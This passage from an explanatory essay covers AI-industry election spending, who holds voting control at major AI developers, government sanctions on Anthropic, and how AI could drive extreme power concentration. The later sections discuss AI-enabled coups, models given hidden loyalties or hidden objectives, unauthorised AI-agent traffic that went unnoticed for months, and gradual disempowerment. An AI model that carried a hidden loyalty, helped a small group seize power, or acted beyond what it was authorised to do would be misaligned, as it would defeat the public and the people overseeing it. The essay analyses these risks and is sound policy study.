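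The AI money came mainly from two networks that disagree about regulation. Leading the Future started in August 2025, the month after the Senate's 99–1 vote, and wants light rules and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his a16z co-founder, Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

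The networks' largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most powerful AI models. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million across all their primaries. Stan's figures are slightly higher: Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

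Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future and still lost. But Leading the Future didn't gain an ally either, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. When two parts of an industry support opposite sides, one of them has to lose, so the share of AI money that backed losing candidates is weak evidence about whether political spending works.

After that primary, the AI groups largely avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and Sledge's sources thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election, $4.8 million, went to support the Republican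 Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, which Graham lost. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes spending by AI groups on both sides in state elections. Smaller sums can matter more there because the campaigns are cheaper.

### Does money change who wins?

Candidates with more money usually win, but many donors choose candidates who are going to win anyway. A Fairshake spokesman claimed that the network had supported winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. In White's count, its candidates won all 74 races where they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If the network's money had no effect, we would expect its candidates to win those 74 races and about half of the 18, which comes to 90%.

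The opposite bias also exists, because groups spend most heavily when they expect a close race or fear a strong opponent. Fairshake's allies wouldn't have needed $64 million against a weak candidate. Brown might have won Ohio by more without that spending, so his win doesn't show that the money had no effect. Democrats also did well almost everywhere that night, which would have hurt any group that mostly supported Republicans.

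The economist Steven Levitt (1994) tried to avoid these problems in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*. He studied congressional races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their personal qualities stayed roughly the same while their spending changed. An extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point. However, rematches are unusual races, and his data come from long before super PACs.

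More recent experiments suggest that the kind of election matters a great deal. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label. This fits the crypto groups' better results in primaries and makes it more plausible that money helped defeat Proposition 40. But the experiments mostly measured the effect of one additional contact, not of outspending the other side ten to one for months. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found in 2022 that television advertising affects less prominent races more than presidential ones.

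### Influence without winning elections

Money can also affect policy without changing who holds office. In a 2014 study, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared responses to 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the government did within four years. The government adopted about 45% of the changes that four in five affluent Americans supported, but only 18% of those that one in five supported. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect.

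Critics replied that the two groups usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the same questions. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53% of the time. This research provides little evidence about billionaires, because it defines "affluent" as the 90th percentile of income, which might describe a successful dentist. It also doesn't test whether money is why policy follows affluent people's views.

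The evidence that donations buy access is stronger. In Kalla and Broockman (2016), a political group requested meetings with 191 congressional offices, telling a randomly chosen set of offices that the attendees were donors and the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but a company with a complicated argument must get officials to listen before it can persuade them.

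In a 2016 study of energy companies, Karam Kang estimated that lobbying changed a bill's chance of becoming law only very slightly, but that companies earned back more than twice what they spent because the bills were worth so much to them. If an AI law would cost a company $2 billion, lowering the law's chance of passing by half a percentage point is worth $10 million, more than any AI developer spends on lobbying in a quarter.

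Spending may also influence legislators whom nobody targets. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) call this the "iceberg theory" of campaign contributions, because a donor can influence a legislator by threatening to fund an opponent, without spending the money. Suppose a super PAC has $60 million and 30 undecided legislators are about to vote on a bill. It can afford to spend $20 million against only three of them, but all 30 have to consider that they might be targeted. If most of them vote as the super PAC wants, the public record will show at most three expensive races.

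This could explain why Fairshake had influence after 2024. In 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a law the industry wanted on digital currencies tied to the dollar, and 18 Democratic senators voted for it. Some of them may have feared Brown's fate, but others may have thought the currencies needed rules. Researchers could learn more by comparing the votes of legislators who face re-election with those of legislators about to retire, who have nothing to fear from a super PAC. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, argues that Brown's return gives lawmakers much less reason to be afraid. If she is right, more of them should be willing to vote against the industry in the next Congress.

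Fear of campaign spending might matter even more for state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the groups backed by OpenAI's leaders and a16z aim to block state rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. A legislator in another state who reads about Bores may decide that an AI bill isn't worth facing an $8 million campaign. But the same legislator can also see that Public First spent more to defend Bores. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overlooked Public First when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

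### What the spending was for

The California campaign is the clearest case of people protecting their wealth, and it fits the amplification thesis well. The richest residents spent a tiny part of their fortunes to keep the rest and to make future taxes harder to impose. Founders' wealth also gives them control of their companies. Zuckerberg said he would stay in California, and he made an agreement with Meta that would have helped him pay the tax without losing his ownership stake.

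Leading the Future's donors had an ordinary business reason to spend, since they own stakes in AI companies that regulation might slow down. Andreessen also believes that slowing AI causes deaths. His belief and his financial interest both gave him a reason to spend, so his $25 million isn't evidence of which mattered more.

Public First is a better test, because Anthropic's money supports rules that would bind Anthropic itself. Laws like California's place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a new company would mostly escape them. This weakens the usual cynical explanation that established companies welcome regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals. Anthropic might still gain, since the rules would also bind OpenAI, and customers may prefer a company known for caution. Its spending is some evidence of a motive beyond profit, but so far it has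 been small for a company valued at close to $1 trillion.

Musk's donations are the hardest to interpret. His quarrel with Trump looked like a sacrifice, because he risked government contracts and Tesla's shares fell by 14% in one day. Musk said he opposed the budget bill because it would increase the national debt, while Trump said Musk was angry about losing subsidies for electric cars. By 2026, Musk was again the Republicans' largest donor. The party had many aims of its own, and donating to it would have been useful both to a contractor who wanted friends in government and to someone who wanted political support for settling Mars.

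## Who controls the AI developers

Founders' power inside their own companies depends on who has the votes. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire the chief executive and can fire them. Each share usually carries one vote, so anyone who owns most of the shares can replace the board and then the chief executive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) have each changed part of this arrangement. Some of the changes protect founders from being overruled or removed, while others give other people the power to restrain them.

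### Shares with extra votes

The most common change gives founders and other insiders shares with 10 or even 20 votes each, while ordinary shares carry one, as Fortune (2026) explains. If a founder's shares carry k votes each, the founder can outvote everyone else by owning slightly more than this fraction of the company:

fraction needed = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

If all other shares carry one vote each, a founder whose shares carry ten votes needs just over 9.1% of the company to hold a majority of the votes, and one whose shares carry twenty needs just over 4.8%. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but has about 60% of its votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet also issues shares with no votes, so it can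 pay employees in stock without weakening the founders' control.

Founders say that extra votes let them plan for the long term. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that seem to support this claim. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most sought-after companies can most easily demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the better returns. Shareholders' returns also don't measure a company's effects on anyone else.

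Musk has even greater control of SpaceX. Before the company listed its shares in June 2026, he held 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that, under the terms in the prospectus, he kept more than 82% of the votes after the sale.

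At SpaceX, only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of fund overseers objected that he can lose his job only by voting against himself. At other companies where some shares carry extra votes, boards usually keep the formal authority to remove a chief executive, according to Wang and Binnie. CII (2026), a council of large investors, pointed out that SpaceX's amended filing also lets Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk could sell most of his stock, lose his majority of the general vote, and still choose most of the board.

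### Missions written into the charter

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that seeks profit but also has a public purpose in its charter. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity."

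Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit, but this duty is weak by itself. Delaware law leaves the balancing to the directors, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of its governance that the legal form doesn't make directors answerable to the public. A company can also drop the status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024 without announcing it publicly.

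A nonprofit parent or a trust gives someone the power to enforce an AI developer's mission. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. State attorneys general supervise the foundation as a charity. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect four of its seven directors.

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, it issued a single share to a company owned by its seven co-founders, who until then had no extra votes. The share carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. Each co-founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. That is roughly 1.4% of Anthropic each, or 10% for all seven. If they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their stock, they will own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the votes. If no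 majority of them agrees on how to vote, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

The founders' majority elects only three directors, because the trust elects the other four. The trustees choose their own successors, although one of the four board seats needs additional approval (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), but *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these descriptions. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently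 capable model, and the trust could presumably use its directors to block them.

The utopian-project thesis would be stronger if only believers in a founder's plan could overrule the founder. Anthropic's trustees don't fit that description very well. They include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist. However, the chair, Neil Shah, used to be a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to effective altruism.

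The trust's power has also been less secure than its four seats suggest. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the trust's designers published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The charter examined by loops contains no such override, so any override is probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by 7 October 2026.

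The trust also took until April 2026 to gain a majority on the board, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics. It lost that majority in May, when one of its appointees resigned, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors on each side, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

The following table compares the five companies. OpenAI's figures date from its restructuring in October 2025, and Anthropic's and SpaceX's from their 2026 listings.

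| Company | Who holds the votes | Who appoints the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The foundation has the decisive votes on directors; it owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27% | The foundation | The board |
| Anthropic | Founders' company 50.1%, ordinary shareholders 49.9% | The trust elects four directors, the general vote three | The board |
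| Google (Alphabet) | Page and Brin, just over half | Shareholders, so Page and Brin if they agree | The board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 60% | Shareholders, so Zuckerberg | The board, though Zuckerberg can replace its members |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, more than 82% | Musk | Class B holders, so Musk |

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters. Their influence comes through contracts, because Anthropic buys computing from both. Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, total about $900 billion over many years, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. The share sale left Anthropic with about $117 billion, enough for less than two years at that rate. Anthropic may therefore have to pursue revenue to pay its bills, even though shareholders can't force it to.

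### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had formal control of the company through a nonprofit, and its legal duty was to the mission, not to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving almost no details.

Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

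OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. But they may also have thought he served the mission better than directors who wouldn't explain themselves. Their letter complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. If the mission comes before the business, that must sometimes be true, but hardly any of the employees who would have been affected agreed.

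A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not from disagreements about safety, the pace of development or money. The episode is therefore an unclear example of profit defeating a mission, and better evidence about power than about motives. Directors can't use their authority to fire someone if the staff will leave with that person and another company has the money and computers to employ them all. Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty if its directors dismissed a popular chief executive.

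### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI's later restructuring was a conflict over money from the beginning. In 2019, it set up a company whose first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond investors' limits would go to the nonprofit. By 2024, OpenAI wanted to replace these limited claims with ordinary shares so that it could raise more money. SoftBank could halve a planned $40 billion investment round if the change didn't happen by the end of 2025.

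OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after objections from former employees, charities and others, and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The October agreement turned the business into a public benefit corporation with no limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, and a foundation committee can stop a model's release.

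OpenAI's foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the limits on investors' returns and got about a quarter of the company in exchange. This was a good trade if OpenAI becomes moderately successful, since the foundation might never have received as much as a quarter of ordinary profits under the old rule. But if AI becomes as valuable as Altman says he expects, the foundation will lose from the trade, because investors will keep most of the profits that the old limits would have sent to it. The foundation also received a right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which reduces this loss but doesn't remove it.

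OpenAI's restructuring favours the amplification thesis over the utopian one. When the mission made it harder to raise money, OpenAI changed the terms that protected the mission. Its leaders could reply that building AGI requires enormous sums and that a poor nonprofit would achieve nothing. They may be sincere, but they could use the same argument to justify removing almost any limit on investors.

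State officials did more than the founders' convictions to preserve the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. Even that protection depends partly on the people involved, because most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to list OpenAI at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

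Musk co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity into a source of private wealth, and later sought up to $134 billion. He lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise.

The lawsuit is also poor evidence that Musk was defending that promise. He owned a competitor, and emails published by OpenAI show he had sought majority control of a for-profit version of OpenAI in 2017.

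### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making models reliably do what people intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues.

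The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and other companies are still training their own models. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay does little directly for the world's safety, though it could help Anthropic protect its next model from theft or prevent it from misbehaving.

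Outsiders can't easily tell what the delay costs Anthropic. Six weeks' share of the $70.7 billion in computing commitments is about $8 billion, but the company can use most of that computing to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so the real cost is probably far lower. The announcement also came ten days after the share sale closed, too late for bad news about the next model to lower the price Anthropic received.

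Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This may be the larger sacrifice, because it directly postpones sales. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. These decisions fit both a company that puts its mission ahead of profit and one that markets itself to cautious customers. A longer delay while a competitor was taking its customers would be much stronger evidence that the mission comes first.

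Because the founders held voting control, shareholders who disliked the delay could sell their shares but had no realistic way to overrule it. The same would have been true of a decision to train sooner.

### The government as a rival

Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million and wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two separate supply-chain laws.

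Two courts reached opposite results on these designations. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that one of them was unlawful retaliation (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models made it a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

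The majority's reasoning could reach well beyond Anthropic. Any developer that updates its models after selling access to them can influence how they behave. A company needs this ability to prevent harmful uses of its technology, but a government that depends on the technology has reason to fear it. SpaceX was in a stronger position than Anthropic when Musk quarrelled with Trump, because officials found most of its contracts too important to cancel. The government evidently thought it could manage without Claude, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic.

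Anthropic's refusal to help build autonomous weapons is better evidence of a motive beyond profit than the training delay, because the company gave up money it could easily have kept. It is still weak evidence for the utopian-project thesis, since a company with no plan for humanity's future could refuse the same work because its owners or staff think it would be wrong.

The government can also restrict products that Anthropic sells to the public. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Shortly before that, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. But *The Many Open Questions About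 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, and points out that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

These episodes complicate the amplification thesis. Technology owners have used some of their wealth to gain influence over the state, but the state used its power against one of the richest AI developers. The Commerce Department stopped two models faster than any shareholder vote could have, yet in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials are preventing harm, rewarding friendly companies or punishing critics.

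### Who can say no?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, put the problem in terms of people rather than machines. They argue that somebody has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action while stopping it still makes a difference, and if they have to answer for failing to do so. They want developers, investors, regulators and users to answer three questions publicly:

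- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer counts only if it names a person and a date, includes a number that others can measure, and either describes a way to stop that somebody has used or tested, or admits that nobody has used or tested one. By this standard, Anthropic's delay partly answers the question about insiders, because it has a date, a length and a chief executive who announced it. But the announcement doesn't give any outsider the authority to impose the next delay.

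Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and compares this to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor differs from these evaluators in three ways: the bank doesn't pay the supervisor, the supervisor has a known series of increasingly strong steps to take if the bank ignores a warning, and the last step can stop the bank from doing something. They found no AI laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop any of its work. The government did stop two Anthropic models in June, but without the published conditions and right of appeal that Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend.

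For the question about speed, they propose that each developer publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. They don't treat either number as a measure of safety, since a longer review isn't necessarily a better one. Checking can fall far behind development. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. If a company starts training the next model during such a gap, it is building on a system whose problems it doesn't yet understand.

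Their proposed first step is deliberately modest, because a developer can publish these answers without slowing down or waiting for its rivals. That modesty also limits what the step can achieve. They expect much of what companies publish to be fluent and impossible to check. They support their approach with fifty older mechanisms, such as referees, juries and product recalls, and say that almost all began as a single rule. But they chose the examples themselves, and failed rules are less likely to be remembered. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

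Large companies have said very little publicly about concentrated power. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for passages about AI. A language model coded each passage for whether it acknowledged any of 24 risks, and people then checked every classification for each company.

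None of the 200 companies acknowledged power centralisation, which the study defines as AI concentrating power and resources among those who own or control it. In a related survey, 272 experts had ranked power centralisation among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030. The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI, among them Alphabet and Meta. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination by AI, but only two acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against human goals.

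Discrimination can lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so a company has reason to tell investors about it. Concentrated power mostly harms other people and may even benefit the company's shareholders. Silence about concentrated power is therefore what we would expect from companies that report mainly what threatens their profits, though executives may still discuss it privately. Companies may also manage risks they don't mention, and mentioning a risk doesn't mean a company is doing anything about it.

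The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because none of them was publicly listed when the researchers chose it in December 2025. Anthropic's absence matters a great deal because its chief executive has written at length about concentrated wealth and power. The researchers collected the documents in January and February 2026 and later invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied. Anthropic and SpaceX have since gone public, so a repeat of the study could include both. It would need to separate warnings about society from warnings to investors about their own lack of votes. Anthropic's prospectus already contains warnings of the second kind.

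## How concentrated power could become extreme

OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, which worked because the company couldn't run without them. If AI systems had been able to do their jobs, the threat wouldn't have worked. Rich people and companies have always needed many other people to carry out their plans, and those people could refuse. Researchers who worry about extreme concentration of power think AI could remove this check on their power.

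Stead and Hobbs, whose definition *PowerBench* (2026) cites, call a concentration of power extreme only when a few people acquire power, others lose theirs, and the new arrangement becomes entrenched. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* likewise argues that power causes harm only when someone uses it to disempower others, politically or economically. Great wealth alone doesn't meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, so it excludes a founder worth $1 trillion whom governments can still tax and courts can still overrule.

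### People who can refuse

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on this subject. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes labour as something valuable that nobody can seize from the person who has it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone planning something on that scale has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable.

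Rulers depend on other people's cooperation too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. States also need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them productive. The paper argues that this investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

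AI could have a similar effect to oil. Suppose a government collects 100 in tax, 80 of it from ordinary people. A policy that makes those people 10% less productive costs the government 8. If AI companies pay 90 of the 100 and ordinary people pay the other 10, the same policy costs it only 1.

Customers can refuse to buy, but a boycott works only if they have money that the company wants. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and most people have money to spend because they work.

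AI would also make it easier to turn money into work. A billionaire who wants ten times as many engineers has to find, persuade and manage them, and organisations get harder to run as they grow. With capable AI, the billionaire could pay for more copies of it, as long as enough computing was available. A person with $1,000 in savings who can earn $50,000 this year has $51,000 to work with, and someone with $1 billion has about 20,000 times as much. If nobody will pay for the first person's work, the billionaire has a million times as much.

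All this depends on AI that can do nearly all valuable work. Hadshar said that if AI had stopped improving at the time of the interview, she would have expected only moderate concentration, within the historical range. She also acknowledges in her profile that tasks only people can do might become very valuable if they held up everything else.

AI systems might themselves refuse harmful orders. According to *PowerBench*, Anthropic's policies forbid helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's forbid eroding civic participation. But unlike a soldier, who refuses on their own judgement, a model refuses because of its training, so whoever controls the training can remove the refusal.

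### Taking over an institution

The 80,000 Hours profile describes three routes to extreme concentration, and the most direct is for a small group to seize control of a government or another powerful institution. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation such a group has always needed. The danger grows if officials have AI systems trained to obey a leader rather than the law, if someone gives the systems a hidden loyalty, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones.

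Mature democracies almost never have coups, but that record comes from a time when every coup needed human soldiers and officials. It would be less reassuring about a government that had automated much of their work.

States have armies and companies don't, which is a strong reason to doubt that a company could currently overpower a major government. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. Armed forces offer much less protection against a head of state, who already commands them and might want AI systems that never question an order. Giving governments more control over AI companies could therefore make a takeover by a company less likely but a takeover by officials more likely.

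Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours describes these as basic and easy to detect. Thorough testing might also expose more sophisticated ones if auditors have enough access and good enough tools. An AI system that doesn't reliably follow its makers' wishes might also turn on those who plot to seize power with it. No single institution makes all the important decisions today, so even a successful takeover of one government would not by itself produce extreme concentration of power across the world.

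### Becoming richer than everyone else

A company could also become so rich that governments and courts could no longer restrain it. No company is anywhere near that rich today. Walmart has the largest revenue, about $680 billion a year, equivalent to 0.6% of the world's annual output of $110 trillion. This comparison overstates Walmart's size, because its revenue includes the cost of goods that other companies made.

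A small company could in principle outgrow the world if it kept growing faster for long enough. If its output grows at a rate g and everyone else's grows at h, the ratio between them after t years is

Rₜ = R₀ × ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))ᵗ

where R₀ is the ratio at the start. A company that began with 0.6% of world output and grew by 30% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would produce half of the total after about 22 years. If its technology spread and everyone else grew by 20%, this would take about 64 years.

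80,000 Hours adds conditions that make this outcome less likely. The company or country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of its income from trade, and stop its technology from reaching others. It would also have to accept the risk that a faction within it would later do the same to the rest.

An AI company could become much larger than Walmart, though. About half of world output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to pay for human labour. A company with a monopoly on AI that could do most of this work might collect a similar sum. If competition instead held its profit margin to the 1% in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, $50 trillion of revenue would leave $500 billion of profit, less than half a percent of today's world output.

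A monopoly therefore requires a lead that competitors can't close. Goldstein and Salib estimate that free models are only about six months behind the best ones. A six-month lead makes a model 1.4 times as capable as its rivals if capabilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. Many people who fear a lasting lead expect AI to start improving AI, making progress suddenly much faster and letting the first company to reach that point leave the others behind.

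Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this possibility seriously but doubt the usual forecasts. They see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, since one set of results can quickly become outdated. AI could speed up AI research even without writing good papers, because much of the work consists of code and experiments with measurable results. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make a monopoly less likely.

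A company could gain great political power without outgrowing its competitors. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, the government would have a strong reason to please them, even if the companies competed with each other and the country still held elections. The AI industry's poor results in the 2026 midterms suggest that voters can still defeat its political spending. But the government still depended on those voters' work and taxes.

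### Losing track of what is happening

Nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful today, so they have good reason to unite against it. This is one of the best arguments that power will remain distributed, but it depends on people seeing what is happening in time. The third route in the profile is damage to the public's ability to understand events and act together.

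Some of this damage could happen without anyone intending it. If technology changes very quickly, people without the best AI may not be able to keep up. Companies may keep their most capable systems secret for legitimate security reasons. People who rely on AI for advice may get answers that slightly favour the company that built it, because nobody checked whether its training had that effect. Powerful people could also cause the damage deliberately, for example by using AI to tailor an argument or an offer of help to each member of a legislature.

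80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex, whose systems advise a government council that oversees AI. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse. Citizens consult their own AI advisers, most of which run on models from the two merging companies. The advisers tell them that the merger serves the country, and the president's proposal fails without anyone using force.

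The scenario depends on nearly all the advice coming from companies with the same interest. If people could also consult a rival's model or a free one, they might hear the case against the merger. AI could also make government more transparent and help large groups of people work out what they agree on. 80,000 Hours says this route is the least studied of the three, and nobody yet knows how much more persuasive AI can become.

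According to the profile, the routes are most dangerous when combined. Wealth and political power can reinforce each other. Wealth can also buy influence over what people learn, and a confused public is less able to stop a takeover.

### Does anyone have to intend it?

The coup scenarios require somebody to decide to take power, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without a plot by humans or AI systems. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster, and a government that does the same may fall behind a rival state. Students and employers then have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes the next round of automation easier.

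Other institutions might not correct the problem. A government can regulate companies, but rich companies can lobby it for weaker rules. Even a good remedy can create a new weakness. If a government replaces lost wages with monthly payments, it protects people from poverty but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues also differ from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar about who ends up in control. A coup puts a few people in control, whereas in gradual disempowerment power may pass to AI systems that make investments, draft laws and select news too quickly for anyone to follow. People could remain comfortable for a long time while their influence shrank, so they might see no reason to object. In the worst case, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, and some might no longer be able to afford necessities.

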